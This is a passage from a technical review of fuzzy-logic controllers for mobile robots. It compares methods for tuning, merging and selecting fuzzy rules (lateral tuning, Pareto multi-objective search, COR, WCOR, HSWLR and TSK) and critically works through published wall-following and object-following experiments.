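Alcalá, Alcalá-Fdez and Herrera (2007), in *A Proposal for the Genetic Lateral Tuning of Linguistic Fuzzy Systems*, restricted the search further by letting it shift a label to the left or right but not reshape it. They wrote the tuned label as a pair, or 2-tuple, (label, α). If neighbouring peaks are a distance d apart, the triangle moves as follows:

(a, b, c) becomes (a + αd, b + αd, c + αd), with −0.5 ≤ α < 0.5.

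In the wall follower, d is 50 cm, so (suitable, −0.1) is the label "suitable" moved 5 cm toward the wall. The drifted "near" would need an α of 0.8, which is outside the method's allowed range. Neighbouring triangles always overlap at least a little, because their peaks are always less than two steps apart. However, (near, 0.49) and (suitable, −0.5) have peaks at 24.5 and 25 cm, so this method does not guarantee distinguishable labels either.

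Alcalá and colleagues suggested reading a shifted label as a phrase, such as "a bit smaller than High". The phrase gives the direction and approximate size of the shift, but predicting the command still requires its exact value, α.

The search can tune the shifts globally or locally. In global tuning, a label has the same shift in every rule, so the wall follower needs 11 numbers instead of the 33 corners of its triangles. In local tuning, each rule has its own shifts, so nine rules with two conditions and one conclusion each need 27 numbers. "Near" then means something slightly different in rules 1, 2 and 3, but stays within half a step of its shared meaning.

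A search over fewer numbers can also be more successful. Alcalá and colleagues compared the chances that a random change moves every label in the right direction, and admitted that this simplifies what a genetic algorithm does. If each number has an even chance of moving the right way, then with five variables and five labels for each, all 25 shifts do so about once in 34 million tries, and all 75 corners about once in 4 × 10²² tries.

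They tested the method on three problems:

- **Length of low-voltage lines in 495 villages, from two inputs.** Most tuning methods had similar errors on test data.
- **Maintenance costs of power lines in 1,059 towns, from four inputs, with 65 rules.** Local shifts reduced the error considerably. Global shifts did worse than some methods that tuned the corners.
- **Heating, ventilation and air conditioning of a simulated building, with 17 variables and 172 rules from experts.** Global shifts did better than tuning the corners, and also better than local shifts.

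For the building, shifting the fuzzy sets sideways worked better than moving their three corners, even though moving the corners can reproduce any sideways shift. Each simulation took about two minutes, so 2,000 of them took almost three days, and the search with fewer numbers to adjust made more progress in that time. The comparison rests on three runs of each method. It also uses the scores reached during the search, so it does not show how the controllers would perform in other weather.

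Alcalá and colleagues also let the search delete rules, which they called rule selection. They coded it with one on-off digit per rule, as Hui and Pratihar had done. In the building controller, this removed about 59 of the 172 rules and improved performance. They gave two reasons for tuning and deleting together. If a bad rule stays, the search distorts good labels to compensate for it. Some redundant rules are useful only because they compensate for a poor rule, so the search can delete them once tuning has corrected that rule.

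### Merging labels that have become alike

Labels that come from clusters of data, or from tuning without limits, may need repair afterwards. Setnes, Babuška and colleagues proposed in 1998 to simplify rule bases with a measure of similarity between fuzzy sets. A common measure, the one that gave 0.72 for the drifted labels, divides the intersection of two sets by their union:

S(A, B) = ∫ min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx / ∫ max(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx.

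The similarity is 0 for sets that do not overlap and 1 for identical sets. The curves for the drifted "near" (10, 40 and 70 cm) and "suitable" (15, 45 and 75 cm) cross at 42.5 cm, where the membership degree is 27.5/30 ≈ 0.917. The shared area is a triangle from 15 to 70 cm, so it is ½ × 55 × 0.917 ≈ 25.2. Each full triangle has an area of 30, so the union is 30 + 30 − 25.2 = 34.8 and the similarity is 25.2/34.8 ≈ 0.72.

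If the designer merges any pair above 0.7, one label replaces both. Averaging the corners puts it at 12.5, 42.5 and 72.5 cm, and it might be called "close". The rules for "near" and "suitable" now have the same conditions in pairs, but their conclusions differ:

| Heading | Conclusion for "near" | Conclusion for "suitable" | Average for "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| away | straight (0) | right (−20) | −10 |
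| parallel | left (20) | straight (0) | 10 |
| toward | sharp left (40) | left (20) | 30 |

The rules in each pair have different conclusions, so the designer has to choose one conclusion or average the two. Averaging reduces the nine rules to six. At 35 cm and +9 degrees, the merged controller commands 14.2 degrees per second, close to the drifted controller's 15, and it follows the wall at about 60 cm instead of 62.5.

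The merged controller is easier to read because one word replaces two that meant nearly the same thing. But none of the five turn labels is centred at −10, 10 or 30, so three rules now end in numbers or need new words. Merging also widens the gap in coverage, since no rule fires below 12.5 cm, compared with 10 cm in the drifted controller, and the robot still drives into the wall.

Hilali, Ramdani and Naji (2025), in *An efficient strategy for optimizing a neuro-fuzzy controller for mobile robot navigation*, used this method on a simulated robot that must reach a target among obstacles. Its inputs are the distances to obstacles in front, to the left and to the right, and the angle to the target. Its output is a steering angle, given by TSK rules. They proceeded as follows:

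1. Record 18,748 examples while the robot follows paths that an expert has planned, and group the examples into clusters. Each cluster becomes a rule with its own fuzzy sets.
2. Merge any two sets of the same input whose similarity exceeds a threshold, by averaging their parameters.
3. Merge rules whose conditions have become identical, by averaging the coefficients of their formulas.
4. Train the remaining sets and formulas on the examples, treating the controller as a neural network.

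The controller that Hilali and colleagues chose began with six rules and 24 input sets, and ended with five rules and 11 sets. Its root-mean-square error in the steering angle was 0.0442. It had 47 adjustable parameters, while two earlier controllers for similar tasks had 81 rules and 441 parameters each. In simulation it found a nearly straight path through a test scene where three earlier controllers took detours or zigzagged. They acknowledged that it cannot get past U-shaped obstacles.

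They did not report the error of the same controller without merging, so the effect of merging on accuracy is unknown. The final training step can also move the merged sets toward one another again, and they did not report how much the trained sets overlap. They tried merging thresholds of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, all too high to merge the drifted "near" and "suitable", whose similarity was 0.72.

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Logic Control for Multi-Robot Coordination in a Cluttered Environment*, merged fuzzy sets during training instead, so that the search could adapt to each merger. Their controllers steer a team of simulated robots around obstacles to reach a target at the same time. After each round of the search, the program moves similar sets closer together and merges two neighbours when one has a high enough membership degree at the other's centre.

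They trained the controllers ten times with merging and ten times without. In simulation, the average path was 186.8 units long with merging and 185.2 without, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. No robot collided in either case. The gap between the first and last arrival was 0.41 with merging and 0.48 without.

The controller that coordinates the arrivals has ten rules with five inputs each. The published rules share 20 input sets, with names such as "very far" and "slow", instead of the 50 they would need without sharing. Each rule outputs two numbers, one that multiplies the speed of the robot nearest the target and one that multiplies the speed of the robot farthest from it.

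Because the rules are written in words, a reader can spot a strange one. In rule 9, the nearest robot is moving very fast, the farthest is moving slowly, and the gap between them is very large. The rule slows both robots, but it slows the one behind more, multiplying its speed by 0.81 and the leader's by 0.95. Chang and colleagues explained three of the other rules but not this one. Other rules may outweigh it when the controller averages their outputs, but an engineer would know which rule to check.

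### Dominance and the Pareto front

With merging or constraints, the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up before seeing the alternatives. The same is true of a single score that combines error and complexity. Cho and Lee, for example, set the penalty for each rule at 100 points before their search began. A multi-objective search keeps error and complexity separate and returns a set of controllers for the designer to choose from.

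Ishibuchi and colleagues began this work in the mid-1990s with fuzzy rules for classification, which assign a case to a class instead of controlling a machine. According to Gacto and colleagues, Ishibuchi's group selected rules from an initial set by accuracy and the number of rules, and later work added rule length. *Finding Simple Fuzzy Classification Systems with High Interpretability Through Multiobjective Rule Selection* describes a procedure in which a program first extracts a fixed number of candidate rules from the data, and a genetic algorithm then looks for subsets that no other subset beats on both accuracy and complexity.

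Multi-objective search compares controllers by dominance. Controller P dominates controller Q if P is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the controllers that no other controller dominates. The five wall-following controllers below are invented examples with two inputs each. Controller B has separate fuzzy sets for each rule, while the others use labels shared across rules.

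| Controller | Rules | Input sets | Error in training (cm) | Error on new circuits (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| D | 15 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| E | 25 | 10 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

If the objectives are the number of rules and the training error, B dominates C because it has fewer rules and a smaller error. No controller dominates A, B, D or E, so these four form the Pareto front. The designer can see from the front that going from B to D adds nine rules and reduces the error by 2 cm, while going from D to E adds ten more rules and reduces it by only 1 cm.

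A single score would have returned only one of these four, depending on a weight that the designer would have had to guess without seeing the table. Adding 0.05 cm to the error for each rule selects E, adding 0.2 cm selects D, and adding 0.5 cm selects B.

The front changes if the error is measured on new circuits. E then has a larger error than D and ten more rules, so D dominates it. This happens because E overfitted the training data. A front computed only from training data can therefore include controllers whose extra rules make the robot perform worse.

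### How a search finds the front

A genetic algorithm needs a way to rank candidates without a single score. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, sorts the population into layers. The best layer contains the controllers that no other controller dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, forms the next layer from the rest in the same way, and continues until every controller has a layer. In the example, A, B, D and E form the best layer and C the next.

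Within a layer, the algorithm prefers controllers in thinly populated parts of the front, so that the final choice is wide. Chang and colleagues used a crowding distance for this. For each objective, it takes the gap between a controller's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the full range of that objective, and then it averages the results. For B, the neighbours are A and D, so the distance is

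½ × [(15 − 4)/(25 − 4) + (9 − 4)/(9 − 3)] ≈ 0.68.

D's value is 0.70, and the two ends of the front get 1. If there is room for only three of the four, B is left out.

SPEA2, another algorithm of this kind, keeps a separate archive of good compromises. Gacto and colleagues preferred it because earlier work had found it more effective for tuning membership functions. They also changed it to concentrate on the more accurate controllers for most of the run, since error is the hardest objective to improve, while deleting a rule takes only one changed digit.

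### Adding the meaning of the labels as an objective

A search that minimises error and the number of rules can still distort the labels. In the invented example, B stays on the front although each of its rules has private sets. Gacto and colleagues therefore gave their search a third objective, an index that compares the tuned triangles with the original ones. It has three parts, each at most 1:

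- **δ, position:** 1 minus the largest shift of any peak, as a fraction of the shift allowed.
- **γ, symmetry:** for each label, the ratio of its left width to its right width before and after tuning, the smaller ratio divided by the larger. The worst label counts.
- **ρ, area:** for each label, the smaller of the old and new areas divided by the larger. The worst label counts.

The index is the cube root of δ × γ × ρ, so it is 0 if any of the three is 0. If the search changes "suitable" to 15, 45 and 75 cm and leaves the other labels unchanged, the peak has moved 5 of the 25 cm allowed, so δ is 0.8. The triangle is still symmetrical, so γ is 1. Its area has shrunk from 50 to 30, so ρ is 0.6, and the index is ∛0.48 ≈ 0.78. If "near" and "suitable" both became the triangle with its peak at 25 cm, δ and the index would be 0.

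The index measures how close the labels stay to the original ones, not how easily a reader can tell them apart. If "near" and "suitable" each move 12.5 cm toward the other, their similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.46, but the index is still 0.79. Narrowing "suitable" lowered the similarity to 0.16 but scored slightly less on the index. Gacto and colleagues called their measures relative and assumed that the original labels had a sensible meaning, preferably one given by an expert. If the original "near" was a poor choice, the index still gives higher scores for staying close to it.

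They tested the method on nine problems of predicting a number from data, none of them involving a robot. For each problem they made 30 runs and compared the most accurate controller on the front with the result of a search that scored only error. The three-objective search produced smaller error on test data, fewer rules and labels closer to the originals. On one problem, a search that tuned only the labels found a version that left them almost unchanged but had a test error about 37 per cent below that of the untuned rules.

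Gacto and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to the variety of candidates that a search with several objectives preserves. That is plausible, but the two searches also used different algorithms, so the extra objectives may not account for all of the gain. When the search could only delete rules and not tune labels, two objectives gave no significant improvement in error over one, though the Pareto front still offered rule bases of different sizes.

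### What a front leaves out

*Multiobjective Genetic Fuzzy Systems* (Ishibuchi and Nojima, 2009) described minimising complexity as maximising interpretability. A short rule list may not be easier for people to understand, and even if it is, the Pareto front depends on what the designer counts as complexity.

If the designer in the invented example counts input sets instead of rules and again uses the training error, D now dominates B, which has few rules but 12 different sets. C returns to the front because it has six sets and D has eight. If the search counts rules, sets and error together, all five controllers are on the front, so the comparison eliminates none of them. Gacto and colleagues left out a fourth objective, the number of input variables, because the algorithms of the time could not handle four.

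The measurements that Hilali and colleagues published allow the same test on a real design. They did not run a multi-objective search, but they tried twelve combinations of cluster size and merging threshold and printed the results of each. Four combinations repeated others, which leaves eight different controllers:

| Rules | Input sets | Error | On the front for rules and error | On the front for rules, sets and error |
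|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 0.0457 | no | no |
| 8 | 11 | 0.0459 | no | no |
| 6 | 12 | 0.0454 | no | no |
| 6 | 11 | 0.0456 | no | no |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0442 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0444 | no | yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0479 | no | no |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0463 | yes | yes |

The controllers with six or eight rules are both larger and less accurate than those with five, so the trade-off appears only at the last step in the table, where removing one more rule raises the error by about 5 per cent. Hilali and colleagues chose the controller with five rules and 11 sets.

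The five-rule controller with ten fuzzy sets is on the Pareto front only if the number of sets is one of the objectives. It has one fewer label to learn than the five-rule controller with eleven sets. Its error is 0.0002 higher, but one training run per setting can hardly establish so small a difference. The published table lists 47 adjustable numbers for both controllers, but with two numbers per set and five per rule, the one with ten sets has 45.

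In all eight controllers, each rule's conclusion is a formula with five coefficients, so neither front shows how much accuracy the robot would lose if the conclusions were words instead.

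## Experiments on wall-following and object-following robots, 2004 to 2015

Hilali and colleagues compared only controllers whose rules end in formulas. Between 2004 and 2010, a group at the Spanish universities of Santiago de Compostela and Granada published papers comparing rules in words with rules in formulas, using the same training examples and robot tasks. These comparisons directly tested whether readable rules make a robot drive worse.

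### Training examples computed from a score

Learning on a real robot takes many hours, interrupted by recharging, and can end in a crash, while a controller learned in one simulated building may work only there. Mucientes and Casillas avoided both problems by computing the training examples without driving the robot, much as the delta algorithm does. For wall following, their grid combines 13 distances, 5 positions in the corridor, 13 headings and 6 speeds into 5,070 situations. For each situation, a program tries all 680 combinations of 17 accelerations and 40 turning speeds and keeps the command that leads to the best state.

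The whole set takes about a second to compute. Mucientes, Alcalá and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Weighted Linguistic Rules to Control an Autonomous Robot*, wrote out a score that uses the same weighting as the delta algorithm:

score = 100 × |D − 1| / 0.25 + 10 × |1 − V| / 0.2 + |H| / 7.5.

D is the distance to the wall as a fraction of the wanted distance, V is the speed as a fraction of the top speed, and H is the heading in degrees. A perfect state scores 0.

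Suppose the target distance is 50 cm and the top speed is 60 cm per second. One command would take the robot to 55 cm, at 48 cm per second and with a heading of 3.75 degrees, which scores 40 + 10 + 0.5 = 50.5. Another would take it to 50 cm, at 30 cm per second and with a heading of 15 degrees, which scores 0 + 25 + 2 = 27. The program keeps the second command because its score is lower, although it leaves the robot slower and pointing at the wall. The examples therefore contain the designer's judgement of good driving, and the learning program can only reproduce that judgement.

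Mucientes and Casillas tried other weights on one circuit and found that the average distance varied by less than 7 per cent. Mucientes and colleagues (2010) later found a much larger effect. With weights of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 for distance, speed and heading, a plain controller stayed 53 cm from the wall on a 70-metre circuit, against a target of 50 cm. With weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the same method produced a controller that averaged 73.5 cm.

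### Choosing rules that work together

A simple way to learn rules from examples is to choose, for each combination of input labels, the conclusion that best fits the examples of that combination. This ignores how the controller blends the conclusions of all the rules that fire. At 35 cm and +9 degrees, four of the nine wall-following rules fire, and their conclusions can blend into a poor command even if each is the best for its own examples.

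The method that Mucientes and Casillas used, cooperative rules or COR, chooses the conclusions jointly. It leaves the labels alone and searches only for the rules, as follows:

1. **Assign the examples.** Each example goes to the one combination of labels that fits it best. The example at 35 cm and +9 degrees goes to "suitable and parallel".
2. **List the candidates.** The candidate conclusions for a combination are the labels that best fit the commands in its examples. If the examples for "near and parallel" call for turns of 15, 22 and 32 degrees per second, the candidates are "left" and "sharp left". COR adds a further option, "no rule".
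3. **Search the combinations.** A search program picks one option for every combination and scores the complete rule base.

If the stronger turn corrects the blend at 35 cm, COR can choose "sharp left" for "near and parallel" even though most of the examples there call for "left". Listing candidates also shrinks the search. With two candidates and "no rule" for each combination, the nine-rule table has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible versions. Allowing any of the five turn labels or no rule for each combination would give about 10 million.

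Mucientes and Casillas searched for rule bases with ant colony optimisation, which is modelled on how ants find short routes by following scent trails. Each artificial ant builds a rule base by randomly choosing an option for every combination of labels. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the square of its trail times the square of its merit. The trail grows when good rule bases include that option, and the merit measures how well the option fits the examples. If "left" has a trail of 0.6 and a merit of 0.8, and "sharp left" has 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 0.23 and 0.06, and an ant picks "left" four times out of five. In each of 50 rounds, 30 ants built rule bases, and the program then tried small changes to the best one.

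The score of a rule base compares the state it reaches in each situation with the best reachable state:

h = (best possible score + 1) / (controller's score + 1).

The penalty for a situation is the square of 1,000 × (1 − h) + 1. If the best possible score is 9 and the controller scores 19, h is 0.5 and the penalty is about 251,000. If the controller scores 10, the penalty is about 8,400. One bad command therefore adds about as much penalty as thirty slightly imperfect ones, which pushes the search toward rule bases without serious mistakes.

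To keep the rule base short, the search minimises

f + φ × f₀ × (number of rules) / (number of label combinations),

where f is half the average penalty, f₀ is the value of f for the starting rule base, and φ is a number the designer sets between 0 and 1. With 80 combinations and φ = 0.2, removing a rule pays off if it raises f by less than 0.25 per cent of f₀. Unlike Cho and Lee's fixed charge of 100 points per rule, this charge scales with the error, so the designer can use the same φ for different tasks.

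### Four minutes against eight hours

Mucientes and Casillas applied COR to wall following in a 2004 conference paper. In 2007 they compared it with an earlier genetic algorithm from Mucientes's group. That algorithm evolved labels and rules together and then merged neighbouring fuzzy sets, which left each rule with its own sets.

COR took 4 minutes and 5 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer and produced 52 rules in words. The genetic algorithm took about eight hours and produced 46 rules without common words. In six simulated circuits, the COR controller drove between 9 and 36 per cent faster and usually kept slightly closer to the wanted distance, though it changed speed more abruptly. Here the more readable controller was also the more accurate one.

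The older genetic algorithm had 23,085 training examples and COR had 5,070, so Mucientes and Casillas also tested the genetic algorithm under conditions closer to COR's. With 5,070 examples it found too few rules, and the robot could not complete any circuit. With COR's evenly spaced labels, the robot crashed or stopped in some circuits, whichever set of examples was used. They attributed these failures to the genetic algorithm learning rules one at a time. If so, COR did well because it chose the rules' conclusions jointly, and evenly spaced labels alone would not have been enough. The comparison is weak, however, because the genetic algorithm came from the same group and they did not compare COR with a method from elsewhere.

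The COR controller, trained to follow a wall at 51 cm, could also follow one at 40 cm. At 30 cm it failed until Mucientes and Casillas cut the top speed from 61 to 50 cm per second.

### Adding weights

In 2009, Mucientes and colleagues gave each COR rule a weight between 0 and 1, a method they called weighted COR (WCOR). A genetic algorithm searched for the conclusions and weights together, using 61 candidates over 1,000 generations, and took about three hours. They compared the resulting controller on six simulated circuits with three others, which came from COR, a method that allows two conclusions per rule, and Wang and Mendel's method. The last of these makes a rule from every example and settles conflicts between rules without searching for rules that cooperate.

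The table averages the published results for the six circuits. The target distance was 51 cm and the top speed was 61 cm per second.

| Method | Rules | Average gap from 51 cm | Speed (cm/s) | Change of speed per control cycle (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCOR (words and weights) | 41 | 2.0 | 51 | 8.0 |
| COR (words only) | 52 | 1.8 | 50 | 10.3 |
| Wang and Mendel (words only) | 80 | 3.0 | 52 | 2.8 |
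| Two conclusions per rule | 73 | 6.8 | 53 | 1.9 |

Mucientes and colleagues concluded that WCOR had the best balance between interpretability and accuracy. It had 11 fewer rules than COR and drove somewhat more smoothly, but the reader also has to interpret 41 weights. The Wang and Mendel controller had twice as many rules, but it needed no search, its rules were entirely in words, and it drove almost three times as smoothly, though it did 1 cm worse on distance. Its figures do not reflect a fault in one circuit with narrow passages, where the robot did not slow down and drove closer to the left wall than to the right.

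They printed the 41 rules with their weights and shaded each rule by its weight, so that a reader can compare neighbours. A rule with a higher weight than its neighbours is predominant, and one with a lower weight only helps them. No rule covers a robot that is at the wanted distance, parallel to the wall and moving fast with open space on its left, which is exactly the state that scores highest. If the controller uses the default described by Mucientes and Casillas, it correctly drives straight on at the same speed, but a reader will not find this behaviour in the rule base.

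The team also ran the WCOR and COR controllers, unchanged except for a speed limit of 38 cm per second, on a real Nomad 200 robot along 49 metres of corridor in their department. WCOR finished in 154 seconds and COR in 172. The target distance from the wall was 51 cm, but WCOR averaged 62.9 cm and COR 60.1 cm. The robot's ultrasonic sensors often misread the smooth closed doors along the corridor, and the team attributed the larger distances to sensor noise.

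### Four kinds of controller, 464 tests

The 2010 study by Mucientes and colleagues compared four kinds of controller on wall following and on following a moving object. They rated the four kinds before testing them, on a scale of excellent, good, fair, weak and poor:

| Method | Form of the rules | Flexibility | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COR | words, shared labels | weak | excellent |
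| WCOR | words and weights, shared labels | fair | good |
| HSWLR | words and weights, with coarse and finer shared labels | good | fair |
| TSK | formulas, separate fuzzy sets for each rule | excellent | poor |

HSWLR, short for hierarchical systems of weighted linguistic rules, is the method that splits badly performing rules into finer ones. Flexibility is how closely a form could in principle fit any desired behaviour. The table's two columns of ratings run in opposite directions, so the trade-off that the experiments were meant to examine is already built into the table.

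The TSK method uses iterative rule learning. It starts each rule from the shared labels and adjusts the rule's fuzzy sets, then fits the formulas, deletes unneeded rules and tunes everything together. The deletion step must keep every example covered, so raising φ hardly shortens a TSK rule base.

The team ran 344 wall-following tests. They drove 84 controllers around three simulated circuits (252 tests), varied the weights in the score (36 tests), varied the target distance and speed (36 tests), and tested in four larger buildings (16 tests) and on a real robot (4 tests). They ran another 120 tests, all simulated, on following a moving object. Each simulated wall-following test consisted of five laps, and the team used the existing error measure for these controllers, 0.9 × the gap in average distance plus 0.1 × the gap in average speed.

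### What the penalty on rules cost

In 2010, Mucientes and colleagues found that no value of φ consistently beat the others, and concluded that raising φ within the tested range could shorten a rule base without losing accuracy. With 5,070 examples and five labels for heading, COR's rules fell from 72 to 63 as φ rose from 0 to 0.5, while its average error on the three circuits was successively 4.6, 5.4, 4.0, 3.8, 3.1 and 5.1. WCOR's rules fell from 79 to 52, and its error was 3.9, 5.8, 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 and 6.2. Neither method's error rose steadily, though WCOR's was highest when it had the fewest rules.

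The earlier papers show a cost more clearly. In 2007, a COR controller with φ = 0.5 had only 40 rules, drove much more slowly on three of the six circuits and kept a worse distance on four. In 2009, the WCOR team varied φ on a single 57-metre circuit with 16 corners:

| φ | Rules | Distance (cm, target 51) | Speed (cm/s) | Change of speed per cycle (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 53 | 49 | 4.8 |
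| 0.1 | 53 | 49 | 49 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 47 | 49 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 47 | 48 | 12.2 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 51 | 38 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 40 | 29 | 19.4 |

Raising the penalty to 0.3 halves the rule base while the speed stays the same and the distance changes by a few centimetres. However, the robot's motion becomes steadily less smooth as soon as rules are removed. At 0.4 the robot averages 38 cm per second and changes its speed by 21 cm per second from one cycle to the next, so it lurches along the wall.

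The 2010 error formula leaves out smoothness and gives speed only a small weight, so slow, jerky driving can have a low error. On the 70-metre circuit, a WCOR controller with 106 rules and no penalty averaged 56 cm from the wall at 41 cm per second, and changed speed by 3 cm per second per cycle. Its error was 7.67. With φ = 0.4, the method produced a controller with 74 rules that averaged 50.3 cm from the wall at 26 cm per second, and changed speed by 15 cm per second per cycle. Its error was 3.69, less than half that of the faster, smoother controller.

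### The best controller of each kind

The 2010 team concluded from the best result of each method on each circuit that TSK was the most accurate. WCOR was nearly as accurate with far fewer rules, and they judged it the best compromise.

However, a designer has to choose one controller for all circuits. For each method, the table shows the controller with the lowest total error over the three smaller circuits, which are 43, 70 and 86 metres long. The candidates were 27 controllers for COR, WCOR and TSK and 15 for HSWLR, including those trained with other weights in the score.

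| Method | Rules | Total error | Average speed (cm/s) | Change of speed per cycle (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COR | 64 | 9.2 | 36 | 3.0 |
| TSK | 150 | 9.4 | 35 | 5.5 |
| HSWLR | 67 | 9.6 | 30 | 2.9 |
| WCOR | 63 | 9.7 | 40 | 6.6 |

The four totals differ by less than the results of repeated laps with the same controller. The best controller of the plainest form was as accurate as the best one using formulas, with fewer than half the rules and smoother driving. Comparing only the best controllers makes every method look better, because the winners are picked after the results are in and a designer would have to test many controllers to find them. But the comparison in which TSK came out ahead also picked its winners this way.

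### Four large buildings

Mucientes and colleagues compared the methods in longer and more realistic surroundings by testing one controller of each kind in four simulated floor plans. Two were office-like buildings with routes of 154 and 146 metres, and the third was a furnished apartment with a 58-metre route. The fourth was a hospital with a 1,046-metre route that had 167 corners and 43 doors. The numbers in the table are error values.

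| Method | Rules | Building 1 (154 m) | Building 2 (146 m) | Apartment | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSK | 120 | 4.38 | 5.95 | 6.67 | 6.62 | 23.62 |
| WCOR | 81 | 5.33 | 6.82 | 5.45 | 7.36 | 24.96 |
| COR | 88 | 9.62 | 8.13 | 4.83 | 6.15 | 28.73 |
| HSWLR | 76 | 5.00 | 6.62 | 11.31 | 7.63 | 30.56 |

The formulas ranked first in the totals, but COR had the lowest error in two of the four buildings, including the hospital, which had by far the longest route. COR was also the fastest there, finishing a lap in 48 minutes, compared with 70 for HSWLR.

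HSWLR came last largely because of the apartment. Some passages there are so narrow that a robot 50 cm from the right-hand wall would hit the left one, so the robot has to drive closer to the right, which increases its measured error. Without the apartment, COR comes last with a total of 23.9, compared with 17.0 for TSK, 19.3 for HSWLR and 19.5 for WCOR.

HSWLR still gained little from its second set of labels. WCOR also has weights but needs only one set of labels, and HSWLR beat it only in the two office-like buildings, by at most 0.33. HSWLR did slightly worse than WCOR in the hospital and much worse in the apartment. It also drove the slowest in all four environments.

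The choice of labels put COR at a disadvantage in this comparison. The team gave COR, WCOR and TSK the same labels, with three for heading, so that only the method would differ. They had already found that COR did better with five labels for heading in 75 per cent of comparisons, while WCOR and TSK usually did better with three. On the three smaller circuits, the COR controller chosen for the buildings had a total error of 17.2 with 88 rules. With five labels for heading and the same φ, COR had a total error of 11.4 with 64 rules. This was lower than the errors of the chosen WCOR and HSWLR controllers (12.6 and 13.2) and close to that of the chosen TSK controller (10.1). The team did not test the five-label COR controller in the four buildings.

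COR's "excellent" rating reflects the form of its rules, not their number. Each of the 88 rules has four conditions and two conclusions, so a reader has to take in 528 labels to understand the whole controller. The TSK controller requires much more reading. If each fuzzy set is a triangle, its 120 rules need 1,440 numbers for the corners and 1,200 for the formulas.

### The real robot

The same four controllers then ran on a real Pioneer II AT, a four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner that covered only the half-circle in front of it. Where the wall turned a corner to the right, the scanner could no longer detect it, and the robot had to search blindly for the next wall. Each controller drove the robot for three laps of a 28-metre path, with all the doors closed and no tuning after the simulations.

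| Method | Average distance (cm, target 50) | Speed (cm/s, target 60) | Time per lap (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCOR | 50.0 | 26.4 | 114 | 3.40 |
| TSK | 46.7 | 27.0 | 119 | 6.23 |
| HSWLR | 46.8 | 18.0 | 154 | 7.09 |
| COR | 44.6 | 25.0 | 124 | 8.32 |

The plain rules came last, and the formulas, at the other end of the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, did not come first. WCOR's lead is partly an effect of the scoring formula. Its average distance varied between laps with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm, and laps that were too close cancelled out laps that were too far. Scoring each lap separately would raise its error to about 5, which would still be the lowest.

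The real-robot trial of 2009 had the opposite result. Applying the 2010 formula to it, with the 38 cm per second limit as the target speed, gives an error of 9.0 for COR and 11.3 for WCOR. The two trials used different robots, sensors and labels, and each covered a short path. Together, they show that controllers learned in simulation can drive a real robot without tuning, but they are too small to rank plain and weighted rules.

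Mucientes and colleagues called their own measure of a robot behaviour's error somewhat subjective, and thought that only watching the robot move could really show how well it performed.

### Following a moving object

In the other task, a simulated Nomad 200 had to stay 150 cm directly behind a moving object. The inputs were the distance and angle to that point and the differences in speed and direction between the robot and the object. These inputs had 3, 5, 3 and 3 labels respectively, which gives 135 combinations. Mucientes and Casillas had already learned a COR controller for this task in 2007, in 7 minutes and 19 seconds. It had 83 rules and made its largest errors when the object turned sharply.

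In the 2010 experiments, the object followed five kinds of path: a zigzag, a chicane, a loop, a spiral, and a mixture of zigzag and chicane. The error was 0.9 × the average distance error in centimetres plus 0.1 × the average angle error in degrees. The team learned six controllers of each type with different values of φ. TSK had the best result on every path except the chicane, which was the easiest and where the team considered the differences meaningless.

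The table gives the average error over the five paths for the best single controller of each kind and for all six together. Jerkiness is the robot's average change of speed divided by the object's, after adding 1 to each.

| Method | Rules, best controller | Error, best controller | Jerkiness, best controller | Error, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COR | 108 | 22.4 | 8.5 | 24.9 |
| WCOR | 104 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
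| HSWLR | 136 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 23.2 |
| TSK | 175 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 21.6 |

This is the clearest case in which formulas helped. The best TSK controller had an error about a fifth lower than the best WCOR controller and a quarter lower than the best COR controller. It needed 67 to 71 more rules, and it was about twice as jerky as WCOR. The other TSK controllers were less reliable, and the average over all six was only 3 per cent better than WCOR's. A designer who wants this accuracy therefore has to train several TSK controllers and test them all.

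HSWLR again reduced readability without improving accuracy. All its controllers had 135 or 136 rules, at least as many as there are combinations of the coarse labels, and the best had the largest error in the table.

Based on both tasks, the team advised designers to choose COR when interpretability must be high, TSK when accuracy matters most, and WCOR for the best balance. The object-following results support this advice better than the wall-following ones, where choosing the right labels for heading mattered as much as the form of the rules.

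### Rules learned from raw sensor readings

A person chose the inputs to all these controllers. Mucientes and Casillas, for example, defined the distance to the wall as the smallest reading in a group of sensors, so a single false short reading could make that distance wrong. In *Learning Fuzzy Controllers in Mobile Robotics with Embedded Preprocessing*, submitted in 2014, Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín let the learning program group the readings itself.

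One robot had two laser scanners that together measured 722 distances. If each distance were an input with two labels, a complete rule base would have 2⁷²² rules, a number with 218 digits. Its controller instead used quantified fuzzy rules, which describe many readings in one phrase. One such rule makes the robot slow down and turn left if part of the distances in the frontal sector are low and the speed is high.

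The sector is a fuzzy set of neighbouring laser beams, and "part" is a fuzzy quantifier, a word for a proportion. The program first calculates the fraction of the sector's readings that fit the label:

fraction = Σ min(degree to which the reading is low, degree to which the beam belongs to the sector) / Σ (degree to which the beam belongs to the sector).

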